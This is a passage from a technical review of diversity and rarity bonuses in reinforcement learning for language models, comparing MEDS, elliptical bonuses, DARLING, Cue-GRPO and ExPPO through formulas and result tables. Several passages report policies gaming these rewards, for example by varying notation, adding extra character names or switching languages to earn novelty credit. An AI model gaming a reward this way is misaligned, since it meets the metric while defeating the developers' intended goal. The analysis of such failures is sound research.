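The first pass over the training problems only fills the memory, and penalties begin with the second. The researchers set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2 for two of their models and used a fifth of those values for the largest. With the natural logarithm, the larger settings give these penalties:

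| Cluster size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The penalty reaches its cap once a cluster has seven members under both settings. A frequent mistake can appear seven times in a single set of 16 rollouts, so MEDS soon penalizes it as heavily as a mistake the model has made a hundred times. In practice, the formula mainly separates very rare mistakes from all the others.

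The researchers trained three models and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks. They mainly compared MEDS with DAPO, the GRPO variant that MEDS builds on.

| Model | pass@1: untrained | DAPO | MEDS | pass@128: untrained | DAPO | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 | 46.6 | 52.5 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
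| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 80.2 | 84.6 |

MEDS had the best average in every comparison and took 6 to 9 percent more time than DAPO. Much of the largest pass@128 gain came from OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B rose from 70.8 to 82.7. Its average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.5 points.

### Did the clusters produce the gain?

To test whether the clusters mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions of the method. A control version put all wrong answers to a problem in a single cluster. The others used either the logits or the changes in logits from one layer to the next.

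| Version | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no penalty | 55.61 | 82.85 |
| Single cluster | 55.14 | 82.60 |
| Changes between layers, all 28 layers | 55.78 | 82.28 |
| Changes between layers, last 14 layers | 55.52 | 83.38 |
| Logits, all 28 layers | 56.17 | 82.17 |
| Logits, last 14 layers (standard MEDS) | 56.47 | 84.00 |

The paper states that every version using cluster information beat DAPO, but its averages support this only for standard MEDS. Both versions that used all 28 layers had a lower pass@128 than DAPO and the single-cluster control. The version based on changes across the last 14 layers had a lower pass@1 than DAPO.

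The control also helps to estimate noise, because it should behave almost exactly like DAPO. When every wrong answer to a problem gets the same penalty, calculating the advantages cancels it. If half of a group is right, for example, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 1 and −0.2. If the training code follows the paper's formula for advantages, the gap between the control and DAPO is mostly chance. That gap was 0.47 points on average pass@1 and 0.25 on pass@128, but it reached four points on one benchmark. Standard MEDS led DAPO by 0.86 and 1.15 points on this model, which is not far above this noise. Its leads of 3.6 and 4.4 points on Qwen3-8B are more convincing, although the paper reports no repeated training runs for any model.

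They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, sort 800 wrong answers into 11 categories, such as calculation errors and missing cases. They then drew pairs of answers and checked whether the clustering matched the model's sorting in grouping or separating the two. Standard MEDS matched on 61.2 percent of pairs, compared with 45.2 percent for the single cluster.

The single cluster is too weak a comparison. It treats every pair as the same, so its score is the share of pairs that the judge put in the same category, about 45 percent. A rule that treated every pair as different would therefore agree with the judge about 55 percent of the time. Standard MEDS beat that rule by only about six points, and the other three versions, at 52.5 to 54.7 percent, did not beat it. Agreement may be low partly because the judge's categories are broad enough to include quite different mistakes.

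In the divisor problem, MEDS correctly grouped the two attempts that assumed the square of a prime but finished with different numbers. It probably erred in putting another attempt in a different cluster, since that attempt began with the same assumption and solved the same equation before turning to a search.

Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing repeated errors cannot lower the expected task reward in a simplified one-step update. The proof works because the penalty falls only on wrong answers, so it would hold even if the program sorted those answers into clusters at random. Claude rated groups of MEDS rollouts as more diverse than groups from DAPO, but its instructions allowed a high rating for a mix of right and wrong answers, even if they all used the same method.

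It is also unclear what happens to wrong answers that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered. The paper lists them as a separate noise set but does not specify a penalty for it. According to the instructions for the code, which Linxi000 published on GitHub as *MEDS*, the penalty applies to wrong answers by default, but the instructions do not cover noise either. If noise carries no penalty, the policy can avoid the penalty by making mistakes too unusual to match any earlier one. If the program treats noise as an ordinary cluster, seven unrelated mistakes would each receive the maximum penalty, as if they were repeats of one error.

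### Rarity without clusters

Tuyls and colleagues avoid the question of which cluster an output belongs to. They measure how much its embedding differs from those of the other outputs, using a formula from statistics called an elliptical bonus:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = κI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the group

Here h is the output's embedding, written as a column of numbers. The matrix Σ measures how much the group's embeddings extend in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small positive constant. The bonus is larger when an output's embedding points in a direction that few of the group's embeddings share.

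For example, suppose a group has three outputs at (1, 0), one at (0, 1) and one in between at (0.8, 0.6). With κ set to 1, Σ has the rows (4.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 2.36), and the bonuses are:

| Embedding | Outputs | Bonus each |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.43 |

A clustering program would have to group the in-between output with the common kind, group it with the rare kind, or put it in its own cluster. The elliptical bonus for this output is slightly larger than for the common kind, because its vector points mostly in the common direction. Without the in-between output, the bonus would be 1/(3 + 1) for the common kind and 1/(1 + 1) for the rare kind, so when kinds are completely distinct, the bonus depends only on how many outputs of each kind there are.

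The formula still requires a choice about how finely to distinguish outputs. The constant κ affects this in a way similar to the number of signs in the hash codes for Atari screens. In the main experiments, each group had eight outputs and each embedding had 32 numbers. Because there are so many more numbers than outputs, every output points at least partly in a direction of its own, and all eight bonuses become nearly equal as κ approaches zero. A very large κ makes all the bonuses tiny.

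The program computes the embedding by running each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model and averaging the model's internal numbers over all the rollout's words. It then compresses the result and subtracts the group's average, so that only differences within the group count. The bonus has a weight of 0.01 in the reward. The program omits it when every rollout in the group is wrong, because the researchers found that rewarding variety among failures reduced performance. MEDS, by contrast, changes rewards only among failures.

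Tuyls and colleagues compared the elliptical bonus with plain GRPO and with an "unlikeliness" method, which favors correct answers that the model was unlikely to write. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each method and measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts. The table shows roughly how many attempts the model trained with the elliptical bonus needed to match the score that each of the other methods reached at 256 attempts.

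| Benchmark | To match GRPO | To match unlikeliness |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46 | 62 |
| GSM8K | 19 | 85 |
| AIME 2024 | 80 | 122 |

At high k (many attempts per problem), the model trained with plain GRPO did worse than the untrained model, while the model trained with the bonus did as well as the untrained model or better. The gain was smaller or absent at low k, and on AIME 2024 the unlikeliness method was slightly better up to 64 attempts. The AIME result is less reliable than the other two because the researchers used the same 30 problems to choose which saved version of each model to test and to test it. The extra run through the frozen model made each training step about 37 percent longer than with GRPO.

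In an experiment without training, Tuyls and colleagues sampled thousands of answers to each problem and used the same measure to decide which to check first. This usually found a correct answer sooner than checking in random order, but it did not help or made things worse with the weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also did not help when the sampling settings made the text much more random. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel in the embedding but were no more likely to be right.

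### The measure decides what varies

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested how the choice of measure affects what a model learns. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on fiction, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two diversity rewards. One rewarded stories whose embeddings were far apart by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them. The other rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and the names of people and places. Each model then wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts. Coverage in the table is the share of available categories (nine genres, three tones and three styles) that appeared among the ten stories.

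| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for distance | Rewarded for categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Genre coverage | 0.270 | 0.319 | 0.382 |
| Tone coverage | 0.717 | 0.616 | 0.832 |
| Style coverage | 0.684 | 0.539 | 0.801 |

Rewarding distance produced the greatest distance, but it reduced coverage of tone and style below its starting level. The stories differed more, in ways that would not help a reader looking for a funny story or one told through dialogue. Rewarding the categories produced almost as much distance and much better coverage.

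The comparison somewhat favors the category reward, because the researchers measured success in the same categories they had rewarded. As a partial check, three people rated sets of five stories for diversity from 1 to 5. The model trained on categories averaged 3.87, while a rival method called DDPO averaged 2.95, even though DDPO's stories had a slightly greater cosine distance. Many of DDPO's stories were unfinished, which may have lowered its rating, and the raters did not see the version trained on cosine distance.

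The category reward also differs from a simple rarity bonus because it favors an even split across categories. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is 3, 3 and 4. If nine stories are somber and one is humorous, the humorous story scores 0.67 for tone and each somber one scores 0.17. The humorous story does not get the full score because one humorous story is less than an even share.

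Names needed a different rule because there is no fixed list of them. The first version scored a story higher if fewer of the other stories used its names, averaged over all the names in it. The policy learned to add names, because each new one diluted the effect of the shared ones. A set of ten stories had 28 different names with the standard Llama model and 62 with this rule. After the researchers limited the effect of extra names, the number fell to 26. Repeated names fell from 4.7 with the standard model to 2.8 with the first version of the rule and 1.5 with the limit.

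### One batch or the whole of training

A program also has to choose which outputs to compare a text with. The elliptical bonus and the story rewards use only outputs sampled together for the same prompt. This needs no storage and always reflects the current policy, but a small group is a noisy sample. If a policy uses two methods equally often, about 29 percent of groups of eight will contain one or the other at most twice, making it look rare by chance. These errors tend to cancel over many groups.

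A more lasting weakness is that a bonus based only on the current group never fades, no matter how often the same kind of output recurs during training. In MEDS, by contrast, a mistake that appears once in every 16 attempts at a problem would reach the maximum penalty after seven passes, if the clustering grouped its occurrences together.

Long memories also have drawbacks. MEDS keeps a separate memory for each problem, so it has no effect on problems that appear only once in training. It also keeps mistakes that the policy has stopped making, so it penalizes a mistake that returns after a long absence as if it were common.

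The stored descriptions can also go out of date. MEDS records logits from the model in training, whose layers change with each update, so the same mistake may later produce different logits and land in a new cluster. The frozen model used by Tuyls and colleagues would avoid this drift, but running it accounts for their longer training steps. Qiu and colleagues also describe images with a frozen model, so their counts stay comparable throughout training.

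Their method combines both kinds of memory by adding the current batch to the stored counts before it calculates any reward. Suppose ten nearly identical images are assigned to a cluster center with no earlier visits. If the method used only the stored counts, all ten would receive the reward for a first visit, but because it includes the batch, each receives the much smaller reward for a center with about ten visits.

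### False rarity and hidden variety

Clustering errors change how much bonus each rollout gets. Suppose seven of eight correct rollouts use a common method, one uses a rare method, and each rollout's bonus is one divided by the size of its cluster. Correct clustering gives the rare rollout a bonus of 1 and each of the others 1/7, but if the rare rollout is wrongly grouped with the others, all eight get 1/8.

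| How the program sorts them | Bonus for each common rollout | Bonus for the rare rollout | Total for the common method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as 7 and 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Common method split into 6 and 1 | 0.17, and 1 for the odd one out | 1 | 2 |
| Every rollout in its own cluster | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All in one cluster | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Under this formula, the bonuses in each cluster add up to 1 whatever its size, so splitting a method into two clusters doubles its total bonus. The outlier in the second row may differ only in notation, yet it gets the same bonus as the rare method. If the program consistently mistakes a difference in notation for a difference in method, the policy can learn to get the bonus by varying its notation instead of learning another method.

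Merging different rollouts into one cluster hides variety instead. In the last row, the rare rollout gets the same bonus as the common ones, an eighth of what it should get. Equal bonuses cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average, so they do nothing to prevent mode collapse. Putting every rollout in its own cluster has the same result. A partial split is more harmful because it rewards a difference that doesn't matter.

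Even a fairly accurate judge will often make a common text look rare. Suppose all ten stories in a group are fantasy and the judge has a 17 percent chance of mislabeling the genre of each one, roughly the rate at which it disagrees with people. It will then assign at least one story to another genre in about 84 percent of such groups. Random errors mostly add noise, but if the judge regularly mistakes fantasy set in a castle for historical fiction, the policy can earn the bonus by setting its fantasy stories in castles.

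## How does a rarity bonus change what a model learns from each sample?

A rarity score affects training only through the advantages, so its effect depends on the rule that combines it with the reward. The same score can encourage unusual mistakes under one rule and heavily penalize them under another.

### Three ways to apply the same score

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem. Five use a common method, and four of those are right. The other three each use a different rare method, and only one is right. With five right answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Plain GRPO gives every right answer an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one −1.29, regardless of the method used.

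Let the bonus b be one divided by the size of the rollout's cluster, so it is 0.2 for the common method and 1 for each rare one. The simplest rule adds the bonus to the reward r with weight λ, giving r + λb. With λ at 0.5, the total rewards are 1.1 for a common right answer, 1.5 for a rare right answer, 0.1 for a common wrong answer and 0.5 for a rare wrong answer. GRPO then computes the advantages from these totals.

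Another rule multiplies the reward by a measure of rarity. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each reward by 1 plus the rollout's total similarity to the others in its group. If similarity were 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, this would divide the reward by the cluster's size. A common right answer in a cluster of five would then earn 0.2, a rare right answer alone in its cluster would earn 1, and any wrong answer would earn 0.

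Hu and colleagues leave the rewards alone and multiply the finished advantage by

w = 1 / f^α

Here f is the size of the cluster, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the rule is plain GRPO, and at α = 1 it divides each advantage by the cluster's size.

| Rule | Common right (4) | Rare right (1) | Common wrong (1) | Rare wrong (2) | Sum of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | 0 |
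| Bonus added to reward, λ = 0.5 | +0.52 | +1.46 | −1.80 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Reward divided by cluster size | −0.08 | +2.52 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Advantage divided by cluster size | +0.15 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −1.29 | −1.45 |

Adding the bonus to the reward helps rare answers whether they are right or wrong. Dividing the reward cannot help a wrong answer, because its reward is zero. But it gives the common right answers a slightly negative advantage, because their reduced reward of 0.2 is below the group mean of 0.225. This makes the policy a little less likely to reach a correct answer by its most common method.

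Real similarity scores are usually less extreme. If six solutions to a problem all resemble each other, their total similarities might range only from 4.0 to 4.5. Correct solutions would then earn rewards between 0.18 and 0.20, so the adjustment would barely distinguish between them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also multiply the two scores in their method, DARLING. They argue that adding scores with different scales can let one dominate.

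When a rarity bonus multiplies the reward, the score given to wrong answers matters. In plain GRPO, scoring answers as 1 and 0 gives the same advantages as scoring them as 1 and −1. But if the program divides −1 by the cluster size, a common mistake gets −0.2 and a rare one keeps the full −1. In the example, their advantages become −0.24 and −1.51, so training penalizes the rare mistake about six times as heavily as the common one, whereas plain GRPO penalizes them equally.

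### A bonus for the whole group cancels out

The most direct way to reward diversity might seem to be scoring the group as a whole and giving every rollout the same bonus D. But equal bonuses cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean:

(r + λD) − (mean r + λD) = r − mean r

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to the reward of every rollout for a problem leaves the advantages exactly as they are in plain GRPO. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and the standard deviation does not change. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that multiplying has no effect either. If every right answer earns 1 + C instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

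A program must therefore convert the group's diversity into a separate credit for each rollout. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act over many steps. It describes each rollout by features chosen by hand for the task, such as how often the agent visited each location in a house. A rollout's credit is its average distance from the other rollouts in the group.

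In the example, let the distance between two rollouts be 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they don't. A rollout using the common method differs from three of the other seven, so its credit is 0.43. A rare rollout differs from all seven, so its credit is 1. The average distance over all pairs is 0.64. Removing a common rollout would raise it to 0.71, while removing a rare one would lower it to 0.52. Fu and colleagues show that, after rescaling within the group, their credit is identical to one based on these changes, so it measures how much each rollout adds to the group's diversity.

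### Why a tiny weight can have a large effect

People often choose a small λ so that the bonus only breaks ties between equally good answers. Dividing by the standard deviation can defeat this purpose. Suppose all the rollouts are right, so each reward is 1 + λb. The mean is 1 + λ × mean b, and the standard deviation is λ × std b. The advantage is therefore

A = λ(b − mean b) / (λ × std b) = (b − mean b) / std b

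The weight has cancelled. If all the rollouts are wrong, each reward is λb and the result is the same.

For example, suppose seven of eight right answers use one method and the eighth uses another. The rare answer's advantage is +2.65 and each common one's is −0.38, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. Plain GRPO gives the same advantages when one answer is right and seven are wrong. If all eight answers are wrong and one uses a different method from the other seven, that one gets +2.65, although nothing suggests it is better than the others.

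The same λ of 0.01 has almost no effect in a mixed group, where the difference between right and wrong determines most of the standard deviation. The bonus's influence therefore depends on how often a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong. If each attempt succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups of eight are entirely right, and at a 95 percent success rate, 66 percent are. Plain GRPO learns nothing from these groups, but with the bonus, rarity alone determines the update.

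Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this result for a related bonus based on patterns in the model's uncertainty rather than on rarity. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems without known answers, treating the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it received +1 plus the bonus, and the others received −1. With λ at 0.1, the bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05, but it could determine the whole update when all eight answers agreed.

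They also tested random bonuses. On CriticBench, where a model judges whether proposed answers are correct, accuracy was 67.8 percent before training and 66.8 percent after training without bonuses. Training with either their main uncertainty bonus or random bonuses raised it to 68.0 percent. The average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 25.5 percent without bonuses, 26.0 with random ones and 27.6 with the uncertainty bonus, whose lead over random bonuses was small enough to be chance. An improvement over plain GRPO is therefore weak evidence that a rarity measure is useful, unless random bonuses do worse. Gwak and Ritter suggest an even closer control, which shuffles the real bonuses among the rollouts.

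Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose eight right answers use the same method, but small differences in wording give them bonuses between 0.500 and 0.503. The division makes these differences as large as those between right and wrong answers. Cluster-based bonuses are safer than continuous ones here because eight answers in the same cluster get identical bonuses, which cancel when the mean is subtracted.

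### When the weight still matters

Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight λ does not cancel. The advantage is then λ(b − mean b), which shrinks along with λ. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, omits the division. DARLING does too, because Li and colleagues found that dividing amplifies noise in finely graded rewards.

Programs also usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter use 0.000001, which is far too small to matter at ordinary weights, but a constant of 0.01 would restore some of λ's influence.

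A further option is to rescale the bonus separately and add it after GRPO has computed the task advantage. Fu and colleagues do this, so λ sets the largest effect that the bonus can have. The table shows the advantage of the rare answer when all eight answers are right and seven share a method:

| Calculation | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
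| Divide by the standard deviation plus 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Rescale the bonus, then multiply by λ | 0.026 | 0.26 | 2.65 |

A weight of 0.01 in one method is therefore not comparable with 0.01 in another.

Removing the division can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) reports a test that trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76 percent of outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, though average accuracy on the calls fell by only about one point. Rescaling the two rewards separately gave the best results on both measures. The second reward was for format, not diversity, but the result is a reason to prefer separate rescaling over dropping the division.

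Another option is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). The filter must count correct answers rather than check whether the total rewards are equal, because even a tiny bonus will make the rewards differ and keep the group in training.

### When a rare mistake beats a common right answer

In a mixed group, a large enough λ lets a rare mistake outrank a common right answer. If being right is worth 1, this happens when

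λ × (bonus for the rare answer − bonus for the common answer) > 1

In the example with a common cluster of five, the difference in bonus is 0.8, so λ must be above 1.25.

A lower weight can still encourage mistakes. An answer becomes more likely whenever its reward is above the group's mean, even if right answers have much higher rewards. If ρ is the share of right answers, a wrong answer has a positive advantage when

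λ × (its bonus − mean bonus) > ρ

On a hard problem, ρ is small, so the condition for reinforcing a rare mistake is easy to meet. Suppose six of eight rollouts use a common method and one of those six is right, while the other two rollouts are wrong in different ways. A λ above 0.2 reinforces the two rare mistakes, but they outrank the right answer only if λ is above 1.2. With λ at 0.3, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.50, each common mistake −0.58 and each rare one +0.19.

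Rewarding a rare mistake could help if it is a first attempt at a method that later works. But the bonus measures only rarity, so it adds the same reward to an attempt with one small slip as to an equally rare attempt that makes no sense.

### Why reweighting punishes rare mistakes most

Hu and colleagues' weight cannot make a wrong answer's advantage positive, because it only shrinks the advantage that GRPO computes. It also has no effect when all the answers are right or all are wrong, since every advantage is then zero. The method therefore avoids the cancellation of λ, but cannot encourage variety on a problem that the policy always solves.

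In mixed groups, the method penalizes rare mistakes more than common ones. With α = 1, the common mistake in the first example has an advantage of −0.26 and each rare mistake has −1.29, five times as large. With α = 0.5, the ratio is still about 2.2. The paper's text is correct that wrong answers remain penalized, but its diagram of the method labels "wrong and common" answers "Lowest Advantage". The formula gives the lowest advantage to wrong and rare answers.

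Dividing by cluster size also weakens the penalty for repeated errors. If five rollouts make the same mistake and share a cluster, each gets one fifth of the penalty, so their combined penalty equals that of a single rare mistake. MEDS instead penalizes a mistake more as its cluster grows.

The advantages also no longer sum to zero. In the example, reweighting cuts the total positive credit from 3.87 to 1.39 but the total penalty only from 3.87 to 2.84, leaving a sum of −1.45. Jin and colleagues derive the effect in their model with one adjustable score per method:

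change in a method's score ∝ H − p × S

H is the total advantage of the rollouts that use the method, p is the method's current probability, and S is the sum of all advantages in the group. When S is negative, every method gets an upward push in proportion to its probability, so common methods get the largest push. The table assumes that each method's probability equals its share of the eight rollouts.

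| Method | Plain GRPO | Reweighted, H only | Reweighted, H − pS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 4 of 5 right | +1.81 | +0.36 | +1.27 |
| Rare and right | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Rare and wrong (each) | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.11 |

Judging by the rollouts' own credit (H) alone, the rare correct method seems to gain more than the common one. Once the nonzero sum is included, the common method still gains more, but its lead falls from 1.03 to 0.31. In this example, reweighting slows the drift toward the common method without reversing it. Methods in a real network share parameters, so these figures are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

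### Treating right and wrong answers differently

Cue-GRPO, the method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026), changes only the credit for right answers. It groups correct solutions by mathematical keywords and symbols, then moves credit from large clusters to small ones while keeping the average the same. In the example, the right answers form clusters of four and one. With α = 1, each common right answer gets +0.48 and the rare one gets +1.94, so both clusters receive the same total. Every wrong answer keeps its −1.29, and the sum stays at zero.

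The trained version divides credit less evenly among clusters. It uses α = 0.8, limits the multipliers, resets some isolated solutions to their ordinary credit, and finally raises all the multipliers so that every right answer gets at least 1.05 times its usual advantage. Before this last step, the theoretical formula would give a cluster of 32 rollouts twice the total credit of a single rollout. The measured relationship implies about 12 times, compared with 32 times in plain GRPO.

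The last step also makes the sum of the advantages positive. By Jin and colleagues' formula, this pushes every method down in proportion to its probability, so it weakens common methods most. To separate this change in scale from the effect of the clusters, Cao and colleagues trained several versions and averaged their scores on a mathematics competition over budgets of up to 128 attempts. Plain GRPO scored 32.6, random clusters 34.1, real clusters with the usual average credit 35.1, and the full method 36.2. This ordering suggests that both the clusters and the extra credit helped, but gaps of one or two points could be chance, since other runs of plain GRPO in the same paper scored between 33.9 and 35.0.

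Jin and colleagues' method, ExPPO, adjusts penalties as well as rewards. It does not use clusters and instead measures how unlikely each rollout was under the policy, compared with the rest of the group. The new advantage, before a final rescaling, is

A + λ × |A| × g × u

The rarity score u runs from −1 to 1 and is positive for rollouts that are less likely than average. The factor g is the group's failure rate for unusual rollouts and its success rate for the others. Rare correct answers therefore get more credit, rare mistakes get a smaller penalty, and common mistakes get a larger one. The rule mainly adjusts unusual answers on hard problems and common answers on easy ones. Because λ is at most 1, a mistake never gets a positive advantage.

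At the paper's λ of 0.2, the changes are modest. If the rare rollouts in the example are all equally unlikely and the common ones all equally likely, right answers get +0.74 when common and +0.85 when rare. Wrong answers get −1.44 when common and −1.25 when rare.

These rules set different standards for a promising but unreliable method. Suppose a rare method appears once in each group and is sometimes right. If the advantages from the example stay fixed, its credits and penalties balance at the following success rates:

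| Rule | Rare and right | Rare and wrong | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +0.77 | −1.29 | 62.5% |
| Advantage divided by cluster size | +0.77 | −1.29 | 62.5% |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.2 | +0.85 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Credit moved among right answers, α = 1 | +1.94 | −1.29 | 40% |
| Bonus added to reward, λ = 0.5 | +1.46 | −0.87 | 37.5% |
| Reward divided by cluster size | +2.52 | −0.73 | 22.5% |

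Dividing the advantage by the cluster size scales a method's credits and penalties equally, so the penalties still outweigh the credits for a rare method that works less often than the group's average. This rule protects a rare method mainly by reducing what the common method gains. The other rules give a below-average rare method more opportunity to improve, but may reduce accuracy. In this example, dividing the reward by the cluster size would reinforce a rare method that works 30 percent of the time and weaken a common one that works 80 percent of the time.

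## Does rewarding rare answers improve results?

In most experiments, models trained with a rarity bonus solve more problems than models trained with plain GRPO, especially when they get many attempts at each problem. The gains are usually a few percentage points, and much of the benefit comes from preventing declines in performance that GRPO causes. In one control experiment, more than half of the gain remained when the training program assigned the adjusted credit at random.

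### Grouping solutions by strategy

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The method divides each rollout's advantage by a power of the size of its cluster. The policy generated eight rollouts per prompt, and a larger model from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-72B, read all eight and described which ones shared a strategy. Another language model then turned the description into cluster labels.

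The table shows the area under the pass@k curve for Qwen2.5-7B with up to 64 attempts. This area is roughly the average of pass@k over every k up to that limit. The tests are AIME, a US mathematics competition; the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test; olympiad physics problems; and medical cases. The last column gives the lead over GRPO as a number of problems.

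| Test | Problems | Untrained | GRPO | Rarity weighting | Lead over GRPO, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 2.6 |
| HLE mathematics | 856 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 | 22 |
| Olympiad physics | 236 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 1.9 |
| Medical cases | 897 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 3.6 |

Rarity weighting had the highest score on every test, but its largest lead, on AIME, amounts to fewer than three problems. The HLE result is based on many more problems, but the advantage over the untrained model disappears with up to 256 attempts, where both score 0.291. The trained OLMo-3-7B also only ties its untrained version on HLE with up to 128 attempts. On Qwen3-8B, rarity weighting beat DAPO and a method that concentrates learning on the most uncertain words by 0.003 to 0.016. The paper, published by Hu and colleagues in the *Findings of ACL* in July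 2026, includes no repeated training runs or error bars for these comparisons, so the smallest leads could be chance.

The absolute values on AIME also look low. Jin and colleagues found that the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 36.7 percent of each year's problems within 16 attempts. Because pass@k cannot fall as k grows, its average from k = 1 to 64 would be at least 0.28, about twice the 0.131 in the table. The two teams used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the gap. The areas are therefore more useful for comparing methods within the paper than for estimating how many problems the models can solve.

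### Variety and quality in writing

Creative writing has no single correct answer, so narrowing the range of responses can do more harm there. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (September 2025) tests DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality score by a diversity score. The diversity score is the share of the other responses in its group that a trained classifier judges to be different from it. If two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two are unlike any other joke in the group, the first two score 2/3 each and the others score 1.

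The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B once per method on 10,000 prompts from real users. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table also includes versions with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step DARLING omits.

| Method | General win rate (%) | Creative-writing win rate (%) | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
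| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

GRPO improved quality but cut the number of different answers by more than half. DARLING improved quality further and restored the variety. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, DARLING raised the general win rate from GRPO's 73.3 percent to 80.4 percent. It also raised the number of different answers from 2.31 to 4.26, which is above the untrained model's 2.95.

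Part of DARLING's quality gain over plain GRPO came from dropping the division rather than from rewarding diversity. That change alone raised plain GRPO's general win rate by 3.8 points, more than half of DARLING's 6.4-point lead. On creative writing, it accounted for 7.0 of the 7.7 points. The diversity score clearly increased variety, but its separate effect on quality was much smaller than DARLING's full lead over plain GRPO. On the creative-writing benchmark's hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1 percent of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9 percent, with overlapping margins of error.

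The variety result also depends on a measure similar to the one DARLING rewards. DARLING trained its classifier on the same human labels as the classifier in NoveltyBench, the benchmark used to count different answers. The test prompts were new, but both classifiers could make the same mistake and count equivalent answers as different, in training and again in testing.

Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead, a simpler measure, was less successful. Writing quality was similar, but the number of different answers reached only 3.59. In mathematics, the policy often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and average pass@1 fell slightly below GRPO's.

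### Counting over a whole run or within one group

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) rewarded rare final answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. Final answers are practical to count because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even over many attempts.

GRPO cannot learn directly from problems where every attempt fails. Even on these problems, the researchers found that models in training produced fewer different answers than the untrained models did in the same number of attempts. They concluded that training on solved problems had reduced the variety of answers to the unsolved ones.

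The basic bonus adapts the upper confidence bound used in multi-armed bandit problems. It equals 1/√N, where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to that problem during training. The program multiplies the bonus by a small weight and adds it to the advantage. It also prevents the bonus from changing how the policy writes the final answer, because otherwise the policy could earn the bonus by putting an unusual number at the end of its usual reasoning.

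Song and colleagues compared this bonus with two alternatives. One subtracts a constant from the bonus, so an answer gains credit at first but loses credit once it is familiar. With a constant of 0.5, the change from gain to loss comes at the fourth visit. The other ignores earlier visits and penalizes an answer for each other rollout in the same group that gives it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on an easier and a harder set of math problems, with three runs for each combination of model and problem set. The table shows results averaged over the four combinations, both for the best version saved during training and for the final one.

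| Method | pass@1: best | Final | pass@32: best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 29.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
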